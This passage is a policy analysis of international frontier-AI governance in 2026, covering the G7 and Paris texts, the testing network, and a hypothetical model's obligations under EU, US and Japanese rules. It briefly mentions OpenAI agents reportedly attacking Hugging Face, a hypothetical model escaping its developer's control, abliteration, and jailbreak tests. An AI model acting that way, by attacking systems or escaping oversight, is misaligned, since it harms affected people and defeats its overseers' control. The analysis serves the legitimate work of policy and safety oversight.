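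Japan benefits when the G7 builds on this process. As 春夏冬 points out, a new international body would require negotiations over its design and leadership, whereas Japan already has a central place in the Hiroshima process. The G7 statement of October 2026 lists the reporting framework among the existing work that governments could use. 春夏冬 is less positive about participation in Japan, where the number of companies reporting has not grown since the first round.

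### Breadth against depth

The Friends Group has 69 member countries, but joining does not oblige a country to regulate developers, and most members have no frontier developers. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much of the risk the framework covers. Reports from Meta and xAI would add more coverage than another 30 from consultancies and software firms.

Still, wide membership has some practical value. A country with no AI law or testing institute can use the code's list of risks to decide what to ask a supplier. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the Friends Group should take good reports into account when buying AI or funding projects. Amazon and Mistral could easily ignore a single small country that did this, but if even a few large members did, the companies would have a commercial reason to keep their promises.

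The process has also kept the United States, the EU and Japan supporting one text while their domestic rules moved apart. A stricter code might have lost at least one of them. Some of the companies that now report would probably have dropped out too, judging by their reaction to the idea of rankings.

But a regulator cannot accept a Hiroshima report in place of its own evidence while the answers remain this general. Japan's planned AI law may offer the best chance of changing this. Anthropic's Japanese arm has proposed that answers to the questionnaire count towards a company's legal reporting duties. Japan could then set minimum contents for the answers, demand more detail when they were too vague, and penalise companies that refused. The OECD could leave its own rules unchanged, and readers in other countries would still benefit from the fuller reports.

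## The G7, the French meeting and the testing network in 2026

The Hiroshima process relies on published answers that nobody checks. In the autumn of 2026, a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, governments tried to agree on something faster and more exact. The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI on 20 October, and France hosted a larger meeting on 9 November. Participants at both meetings called for governments to share warnings about serious incidents. Those at the French meeting also promised comparable test results, but the United States did not sign the closing document.

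By then the companies themselves were asking for cooperation. On 23 September France convened a session of the UN Security Council, where Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves (Japan Today, *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). A day earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

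### The G7 ministers on 20 October

The October meeting took place online under France's G7 presidency. All seven members, including the United States, took part, as did the EU and the OECD. The meeting followed up the June summit at Evian, where G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. After the October meeting, France issued a chair's statement, which 春夏冬 describes from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

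The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first comes from the models themselves and includes cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second comes from malicious people who use models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. This list is much narrower than the Hiroshima code's and close to those of California and the EU code, so governments already agree fairly well on which dangers are worst.

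The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. In the statement, they noted that several approaches are already converging within members' jurisdictions. They called for a coordinated and converging approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them.

That would not require identical rules. California and the EU, which now treat a theft of model weights differently, could adopt the same definition of an incident and keep their own reporting deadlines. A regulator in Tokyo could then at least compare the number of incidents in California with the number in the EU.

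春夏冬's account does not mention Solomon's organisation. The statement instead favours using existing work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. It names the international testing network, the main standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

It also raises the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's own work, which currently runs through four channels:

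- the digital and technology working group
- the cybersecurity working group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies
- the Cyber Expert Group, made up of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7

Suppose criminals stole a frontier model and used it to break into payment systems in three countries. Central banks would discuss the damage in one group and cybersecurity agencies the method in another. If the thieves worked for a foreign state, diplomats would discuss it in a third. The officials who know the developer best might belong to none of these groups. A high-level group could connect these discussions during a fast-moving crisis, which is one of the cases the statement covers. According to the statement, the ministers were able to consider such a group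 as one of several possible measures, but they did not set it up.

### What a chair's statement commits governments to

The G7 foreign ministers issued an agreed declaration after meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November. FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), published by the British foreign ministry, opens with "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers". Every government has accepted the text of an agreed declaration, whereas a chair's statement is the host's own account of a discussion.

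The October text attributes views more carefully. It presents the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier AI are inherently global as the French presidency's, not that of the ministers as a group, so a government that disagreed could treat it as France's opinion. Neither an agreed declaration nor a chair's statement creates legal duties. But a government that ignores an agreed declaration contradicts its own words, which its partners can quote back to it, while a chair's statement gives them much less to quote.

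France may have chosen this form to save time, since negotiating an agreed text for an online meeting is slow. It may also have doubted that the United States would accept one. The digital ministers had agreed on a declaration in May, so the October statement was a weaker kind of text than theirs, even though its subject was more urgent.

The high-level group's prospects depend a good deal on the United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. A group of officials who phone each other in a crisis falls far short of such a scheme, and the administration might accept one on cybersecurity grounds. It seems less likely to use its presidency to bring other countries' safety rules closer together.

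### The French meeting of 9 November

About 50 people, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of major AI labs, joined President Macron's meeting in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Altman, Amodei and Microsoft president Brad Smith among the participants. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part.

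France published the closing document as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It contains promises on testing, developers' responsibilities and incidents.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. This would help with the main weakness of the Hiroshima reports, which is that outsiders can hardly compare them. However, the document does not specify who decides whether a finding is sensitive. If developers decide this alone, they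 could withhold the results that matter most.

The developers' most specific promise is to have mechanisms that can shut down any model under their control, "including during training and internal use". This clearly covers internal experiments like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which the EU's AI Act may not cover, but a shutdown mechanism only helps if someone notices the problem.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company could plausibly claim to comply without changing what it does now. Developers also only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This is a particular problem for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights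 can alter them.

Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies must already obey binding standards in the countries where they operate, and where a country has neither set nor recognised any standards, there is nothing to comply with. The commitment is useful when a country's authorities recognise standards set elsewhere. For example, if Japan recognised parts of the EU code, companies that signed in Paris would have promised to follow them.

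In the section on incidents, the signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they only recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline for alerts and names no one to receive them. Governments do commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. They also recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

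The French safety centre CeSIA complained that the declaration cannot be enforced, Stanciuc reports. That is correct, and the text also sets no shared limits on risk, but neither does the EU code. The bigger difference between the two is that nobody under the Paris text has the European AI Office's power to challenge a company's reasoning.

### Two lists of signatories

Governments published different lists of signatories. The first column below follows the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the second follows the Dutch version.

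| Signatory | Canadian list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | Yes | Yes |
| Sakana AI | Yes | No |
| LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri (research and civil-society groups) | Yes | No |

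Sources disagree about whether Japan signed. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Prime Minister Takaichi called for closer cooperation but did not sign. The Canadian list is consistent with this report, but the Dutch list contradicts it.

The Dutch list is probably the later one. Canada last updated its page on the evening of the meeting and noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch ministry published its version the next morning. The Dutch and French host's versions also both include "verification" in a passage on urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not. So Japan and the UK may have joined after the first list went out. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November and the Dutch list oddly leaves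 out Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a Jiji Press report, covers Takaichi's warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control and her call for international cooperation, but mentions neither a signature nor a refusal. If Japan did hesitate, timing may be one reason. Two days later, Japanese officials presented their first draft of binding safety duties, and they may have wanted to check that the language on compliance and liability did not commit them in advance. This is a guess, and Japan's long support for voluntary codes is evidence against it.

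The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. Bessent's presence shows that Washington wanted to be in the discussion. Trump's speech at the UN is the best available evidence of why it did not sign, since the administration could easily have seen a common evaluation framework as the start of the scheme he rejected. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Meta had attended an earlier meeting with Takaichi and other leaders, apparently the AI session at Evian.

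The EU did not sign as a body, and neither did Germany or Italy. Their absence matters less than that of the United States, because the AI Act already binds developers throughout the EU and three member states signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, by contrast, can promise to publish findings and warn other governments, but the US government might not let them.

### What the testing network has done

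Both the G7 statement and the Paris text rely on the same body for comparable tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is a partnership of national bodies and has no legal power to demand access to a model.

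In a joint exercise, several institutes run the same tests and compare their methods. The comparison matters because two competent teams can get different scores from the same model if one worded a question differently, allowed more attempts or used a different version of the software. If British testers find a model safe and Japanese testers do not, a regulator needs to know whether the difference comes from the model or the method.

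The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, in time for the network's launch. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and how often it made up facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

The second exercise, in early 2025, was much larger. Singapore's institute led others in testing two open models in ten languages, including Japanese, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, and also tried to jailbreak the models. Both people and a language model graded the answers. Safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, and the automated grader was not equally reliable everywhere. A regulator therefore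 cannot assume that a model that passed its safety tests in English is equally safe in Japanese, or that an automated grader will detect any difference.

A third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test because they take many steps and use tools, so a small change in the test environment can change what they do. The institutes focused on problems with testing methods and did not try to rank the models.

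These exercises are good groundwork for accepting another country's evidence, but regulators are still some way from doing so. The institutes worked largely with public tests and models that were already available, whereas the most important evidence concerns a new model before release. The results also show how much can go wrong when testers use slightly different methods, which gives regulators reason to be cautious about relying on each other's reports.

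American participation has been uneven. The US institute hosted the network's first meeting and helped run the pilot, but the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing the word "safety". The network dropped the word from its own name that December, which probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member. Measurement is also less contentious than regulation, because a government can help develop a test without accepting any rule for models that fail it.

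If the United States stayed in the network in name only, cyber testing would suffer most, because the NSA has classified tools and information that other members lack. The other institutes could still do useful work, since the UK's has tested several American models before release by agreement with their developers. Some members are also building closer ties in pairs, which can let governments that trust each other share results they would not give to the whole network. On 13 October the UK and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and work together on technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

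### Technical standards arrive late

The G7 statement also names ISO and IEC, which write most international technical standards, and the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A shared standard can connect different laws without changes to them, because authorities in each jurisdiction can accept a certificate based on that standard.

ISO and IEC have already produced a standard that works this way. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks. Anthropic was certified under it in January 2025, and customers in Tokyo and Paris can rely on the same certificate. However, the standard covers the company's procedures and does not require a model to pass any particular test for dangerous abilities.

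New standards usually take about three years, because national committees have to agree on drafts and then vote, but a frontier model may be out of date in one year. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline even though it was set by law. The request concerned high-risk uses of AI, so finishing the work would still not give frontier developers a standard for their models.

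ETSI has shown that a standards body can move faster when someone else has done the drafting. The UK spent months consulting on a voluntary code for the cybersecurity of AI before publishing it in January 2025, and ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April. Frontier safety could follow the same route, with a small group of experts writing a code, companies trying it out, and a standards body then adopting the parts that work.

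### The AI summits and Japan's plan to host

The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Diplomacy* lists four AI summits so far: Bletchley in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. The summits' priorities changed, and so did their titles, from AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to AI Action Summit in Paris and AI Impact Summit in Delhi.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The most concrete result of the summit series came at Seoul, where sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. California, New York and the EU have since written some version of a safety framework into binding rules or the code attached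 to them. The companies' promise gave legislators a practice to copy, though it did not cause those laws by itself.

The Paris summit was less successful on safety. According to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, the declaration had about 60 signatories, including Japan and China but not the United States or the UK. The Delhi summit gave more attention to development and access. The Week's *How India, Japan forged a new AI pact* (2026) lists the Trusted AI Commons platform and a vision of "AI for All" among the summit's results. In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (2026), Takaichi told delegates that countries should share an "interoperable ecosystem" that keeps AI's risks low.

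Japan now wants to host its own summit. On 10 July Takaichi told her minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, to arrange it quickly with other countries, according to the prime minister's office (首相官邸). She repeated the aim at the French meeting in November, but spoke only of an early date, not a specific one.

Hosting a summit would give Japan the kind of influence it had in 2023 as G7 president, a role it will not hold again until 2030. A summit could also bring in countries outside the G7, such as India. Japan and India agreed in July to cooperate on the security of AI systems, especially in critical infrastructure, according to an India-Japan statement published by Japan's foreign ministry. The UK has a similar opportunity and wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes China as well as the United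 States, so an agreement there would be harder to reach than one in the G7 but would cover far more of the world's frontier developers.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States stayed out of the Paris text but was setting up separate AI talks with China. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, stressed keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

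These talks have an advantage over the G7 and the French meeting because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the testing network. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and attacked American systems, a direct line to Beijing would help more than a common format for publishing test results.

But a channel between two governments gives the EU and Japan no right to the information shared through it. They could learn of an incident days later, or only from the press, even if the model involved had millions of users in Europe or Japan. The channel also gives companies no common rules to follow, because neither government has published the guardrails. The United States could take part in both kinds of forum, and its officials attended the G7 and French meetings. But so far it has announced an incident channel with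 its main rival, while the one its allies want is still an idea to explore.

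## One model under every regime

The meetings of autumn 2026 left each government's own rules in place, so a company that sells one model in the United States, Europe and Japan still has to work through them separately. An invented example shows how far they differ. Suppose a Californian developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion plans a model called Kestrel. It will have 400 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses to process any one token, and 30 trillion training tokens. The standard estimate gives:

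6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than seven times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but only 72% of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws. We assume that the developer has no larger model and has signed the EU code of practice, and that Japan has already enacted its draft bill.

### Training

On 1 February 2027 the executives approve a 90-day training run. At a steady pace, Kestrel would cross the EU threshold on the 13th day. The company already knows this on 1 February, so it must notify the European Commission by 15 February. If it notifies the Commission that day, the code gives it until 15 March to finalise its safety framework and until 22 March to send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

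The developer has no obligations under California's SB 53 at this stage, but it has to keep tracking the computation it uses, because the law counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Another 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 39% of the original run, would bring Kestrel to the threshold. Reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason could plausibly use that much. The developer could also stop just below the threshold and avoid the law.

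The operation count is irrelevant under the US order of June 2026. The developer can ask the government during development whether Kestrel will be a covered frontier model, but the answer depends on a classified test of the model's hacking ability.

Faisal reports that Japan's bill would have the government designate providers by the performance of their products and the size of their user base in Japan, though this detail is as provisional as the fines in the same article. A company with a popular chatbot there could therefore be designated before Kestrel exists, while a newcomer with an equally dangerous model might not be designated until well after its launch.

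### Release

Suppose the National Security Agency designates Kestrel in June. The developer plans to give it to selected banks and security firms on 1 August and to the public on 1 September. If the developer joins the voluntary review, the government can have access from 2 July. The order does not oblige the developer to wait for approval, though after the events of June 2026 the developer would be unwise to ignore a request for delay.

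In Europe, the developer must test Kestrel, reduce its risks and protect its weights. Under the code, it must also decide that the remaining risks are acceptable before it goes ahead. Its model report is due by 1 September, or by 22 September if it sends an interim report first. But if one of the banks selected for the American partner stage is in Frankfurt, the Commission could argue that Kestrel reached the EU market on 1 August, which would bring the deadline forward by a month.

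Japan's bill would require safeguards, such as making Kestrel refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack. Faisal adds that providers of AI with offensive cyber abilities would have to verify their users, and that the AI Safety Institute would judge whether safeguards are adequate. It isn't clear whether the institute would do this before a model is released. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, one of the current law's 28 articles in substance addresses companies, and two sets of non-binding guidelines, from December 2025 and March 2026, fill in what the government expects of them.

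### A theft and a blackout

On Monday 11 October the developer learns that criminals have stolen Kestrel's weights and used the model to cut off power in parts of Lyon and Osaka. Several people are injured.

The EU code sets a separate deadline for each kind of harm: 13 October for the disruption to the power network, 16 October for the theft and 26 October for the injuries. A sensible company would cover everything it knew in one report by the 13th. It would then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

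SB 53 would not require a report to California, even if the thieves took the weights from a server in San Francisco, because Kestrel did not pass 10²⁶ operations. If it had, the developer would have had until 26 October to tell the state, or 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if the attacks still threatened lives. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 14 October. The published federal order does not require incident reports.

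In Japan the developer would have to report the blackout, but press accounts of the bill give no deadline. According to Faisal, a false report would carry a penalty. Inadequate safeguards would lead first to a recommendation, so a developer that reported honestly and followed the recommendation would pay nothing under this law.

No authority can recall the stolen copy. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw Kestrel from the European market, but this would cut off paying customers while the thieves could keep using their copy. A quick description of how the attack worked would help operators of other power networks more, but none of these laws requires the developer to send them one.

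| | EU | California and New York | US order of June 2026 | Japan's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Above 10²⁵ operations: Kestrel is covered | Above 10²⁶: Kestrel is not covered | Classified cyber test: covered in this example | Capability and use in Japan: probably covered |
| Duty before release | Test the model, reduce its risks and secure it | None; above the line, publish a safety framework and, in California, a model report | None; voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Safety measures; timing undecided |
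| Information to government | Notice within two weeks; model report by release, or up to 15 business days later | None; above the line, California gets summaries of risks from internal use | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Answers when officials ask |
| Incident report | 2 to 15 days under the code | None; above the line, 15 days or 24 hours in California and 72 hours in New York | None in the published text | Required; deadline undecided |
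| Maximum penalty | €1.5 billion | None; above the line, $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None in the order; export controls have their own | ¥100 million, according to Faisal |
| Public disclosure | Summary of training content; safety summaries only where necessary | None; above the line, the framework and, in California, the model report | None in the published text | None described so far |

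### €1.5 billion against $1 million

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of the developer's €50 billion turnover, or €1.5 billion, which equals about 11 days of turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of turnover if a dollar and a euro are treated as equal. The state would have to prove about 1,500 violations to reach the EU maximum, but it could not prove any for Kestrel because the model is below California's threshold.

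These fines are maximums, and a company can also lose money when its model is shut down. If Kestrel brought in a tenth of the developer's turnover, an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's in June would cost the developer about €250 million. The US government could cause that loss by sending a letter under export law, although the order that sets up its review contains no penalty.

### Frontier models below the frontier line

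A model of Kestrel's size may well be among the most capable of its time. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

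If Kaplan is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the main threshold in California and New York. The laws could still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But California's duty to publish a report at release applies to each model separately, so a company could have to publish one for a large, mediocre model but not for a smaller, more dangerous one.

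Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold weaker each year. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train at the start of 2027 would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after that. By the start of 2030 it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ and fall below even the EU's threshold. Larger training runs have the opposite effect, bringing more models over the threshold. The same threshold can therefore catch too many harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

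Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A state regulator therefore can't rely on outside estimates to tell whether a company should have reported. It has to ask the company, which has no duty to volunteer its figures if it has concluded that it is below the threshold.

Compute thresholds still have an advantage over capability tests because developers know how much compute they will use before training starts. The Commission heard about Kestrel in February, months before there was a model to test. The better remedy for Kaplan's problem is therefore to keep a low compute threshold as a first filter and use tests to decide which models need the heavier duties. The EU's rules already come close to this, since the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate one below it.

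Anthropic's proposals have moved in this direction. In June 2026 it called for governments to have legal power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Digital Applied's *Anthropic’s AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), a summary for businesses, puts the threshold for mandatory testing at 10²⁵ operations. Those tests would be required for Kestrel, although the law of its developer's home state does not cover it.

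### Writing a capability test into law

The case for testing capability is that tests measure something much closer to the danger than training compute does. A model that can break into a hospital's network poses the same threat whether its training took 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁶. Tests can also capture what a model gains from using extra compute while answering.

Turning a test into a rule that a court can apply is harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. Only some have access to the model, and the testers measure how much it raises the success rate. A legislature might impose the heavier duties when a model raises the rate by 15 percentage points.

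Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed without Kestrel and 30 of 100 succeed with it. The measured difference is ten points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so Kestrel might be well over the legal line or might give no help. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points, and the developer could show that Kestrel was below the legal line. But few companies or regulators could recruit 2,000 novices for every new model, and the result would still depend on how well the simulation matched a real attack.

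A general score would take less work, because developers already run many of the benchmarks behind it. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, a lawyer could use that range to argue that the model was above or below it.

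Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so a ten-point rise at one part of an index may represent a much bigger improvement than a ten-point rise at another. This matters a great deal for Dario Amodei's proposal that a lab should wait before using a "much stronger" model to build the next one, because applying it requires deciding how large an improvement counts as "much stronger". It matters less for a rule that covers any model scoring above a known dangerous one, because that rule only needs a ranking.

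Evaluation methods also "become outdated within months", according to a warning from Anthropic quoted in Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). Anthropic used this as an argument against rigid government standards. It later supported mandatory tests, but the problem remains. A statute that names a particular benchmark could be useless before it takes effect.

The practical answer is for the legislature to define the danger and let an expert agency choose and update the test. The agency still has to decide how much of the test to publish. If it publishes the exact questions, developers can train a model to pass them, and some questions would help an attacker. If it publishes nothing, as with the American cyber test, developers can't plan. It could reasonably publish the abilities it measures, the scoring method and some practice tasks, and keep the actual tasks secret.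 The Japanese working group wants criteria that companies can predict, so this would suit it better than a wholly classified test.

### Differences that a common code could remove

Much of the extra work for Kestrel's developer comes from differences in reporting procedures rather than disagreement about safety. The EU, California and New York set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and Japan may soon add another. A common code could provide shared definitions of weight theft, loss of control and serious cyberattack, and a single form for reporting them. The developer could complete the form by the earliest deadline and send it to every authority that requires a report.

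Governments could also agree on how to count compute, including whether to include failed training runs, training on text written by another model, and later fine-tuning. Kestrel would still be above one threshold and below the other, since only lawmakers or regulators with delegated powers can change the thresholds, but everybody would be comparing the same number. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a code could specify how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are on. The testing network has already shown that small choices like these can change a result.

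Other differences would survive even a perfectly drafted code, because governments want incompatible things:

- **Secrecy.** American officials want to keep their cyber tests classified. The AI Office wants a report with full results, and California wants a public account from developers above its line. The EU code lets a company omit what national security law forbids it to share, which keeps the company within the rules but leaves the AI Office without the evidence.
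- **Foreign access.** Suppose the Commission demands access to Kestrel in October, after the blackout in Lyon, and the US Commerce Department has just barred foreigners from using it. The developer cannot obey both.
- **Stopping a release.** Washington has shown that it can delay a launch, and the Commission can restrict a model in Europe. Neither is likely to let the other decide on its behalf.

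The second of these is the hardest for a developer, because one government forbids what another requires. Different decisions on release are easier to handle. If the United States clears Kestrel and the EU does not, the company can comply with both by selling it in the United States and withholding it in the EU, though it loses money.

### One evaluation and one report

Anthropic Japan proposes that one evaluation and one report be valid in several countries, and that Hiroshima reports count towards legal duties. These changes would save the company work and could also help governments that have few testers of their own.

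"Valid" could mean that regulators accept a test's measurement, or that they also accept the decision based on it. Suppose a test finds that Kestrel can complete 12 of 20 tasks in an imitation company network. The AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute could both accept that number without repeating the test. They might still disagree about whether Kestrel is safe enough to sell, since Japan might be more worried about its power companies or less confident in the developer's safeguards. Governments could plausibly agree to accept each other's measurements but are much less likely to accept each other's decisions.

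Japan would have the least to change, because it is still writing its bill. The bill could let a developer submit a report prepared for the EU or California if the report covered Japan's questions, while still allowing the government to demand more information. Japan would also need some tests of its own, since the network's exercises showed that safeguards can work differently in different languages.

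Without new legislation, the European AI Office could publish a list of which parts of a foreign evaluation it would accept as evidence and what a developer would have to add, such as an assessment of large-scale manipulation. Giving a foreign authority's approval legal force in the EU would probably require a change to the Act or an international agreement. Confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can pass on, but they do not obviously prevent a developer from sending its own report to Tokyo. For Kestrel, that would be the quickest way to share the evidence.

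California's legislature would have to amend SB 53, which lets the state recognise only federal standards, and only for incident reports. It would also have to decide whether a confidential European report could replace a published Californian one. The confidential report probably shouldn't, because publication lets employees, customers and journalists compare a company's promises with its conduct. New York's Department of Financial Services could perhaps use its rulemaking power to accept a common incident form, but the report would still be due within 72 hours.

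The federal government would have to make the most difficult change. It would have to release a short statement of what Kestrel could do, how the testers established this and how certain they were, and let the developer share it with foreign regulators. The test tasks themselves could stay classified. Without permission to share the statement, the most informative cyber evaluation of Kestrel would remain useless outside the United States, and other governments would have to pay for a weaker version.

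A more basic problem with the proposal to count Hiroshima reports is that they are annual and too general. Anthropic Japan itself suggested that the law require a risk report every six months, and a Japanese official could not learn from a Hiroshima report whether Kestrel could attack a power network.

The OECD could fix part of this by adding each model's name, test dates and main results to the public reports, with an update every six months. But public reports can't contain everything a regulator needs. Japan could instead treat the public report as the first part of a legal filing and require a confidential annex with test results and security details.

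*Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, from the American think tank CSIS, suggests that the Japanese government could already use the Hiroshima framework when it investigates advanced models under the 2025 law. Officials could try this before the new bill passes by asking companies that have filed a report to supply the annex voluntarily. The replies would show which questions companies can answer easily and which they will answer only if the law requires it.

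## Can voluntary codes and flexible forums set workable standards?

Governments relied on voluntary international texts long before AI. In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal examined why governments often prefer soft law to hard law when they make rules together, rather than treating soft law as failed hard law. They argued that soft law is faster and more flexible, limits sovereignty less, and also makes compromise easier between parties that want different things.

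In this theory, a rule can be harder or softer in three ways: obligation (whether it binds), precision (how exactly it describes what to do) and delegation (whether a third party applies or interprets it). The Hiroshima code is soft in all three. The EU code of practice is voluntary, but it is precise, and the AI Office reads the reports. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it contains no tests or thresholds for frontier models, and each state chooses how to apply its principles to private companies. A developer can therefore face less demanding standards under a treaty than under a voluntary code.

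The G7's experience supports the claim about speed. It finished the Hiroshima code in under six months, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. No parliament had to ratify the code, while a US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The code also suited governments with different legal systems. Soft law can also become binding later, as it did when California and New York required the safety frameworks promised at Seoul.

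Soft law isn't guaranteed to harden into binding law, though. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other, although scholars had mostly treated them as alternatives or complements. The dispute over US state laws could become an example. If Congress displaced the California and New York statutes and left only the voluntary federal review, soft law would replace hard law.

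### How well companies have kept their promises

The most common complaint about voluntary codes is that nobody checks whether companies do what they promised. Several groups of researchers have tried to check from the outside.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, lowest at 13%. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect anything the companies have published since.

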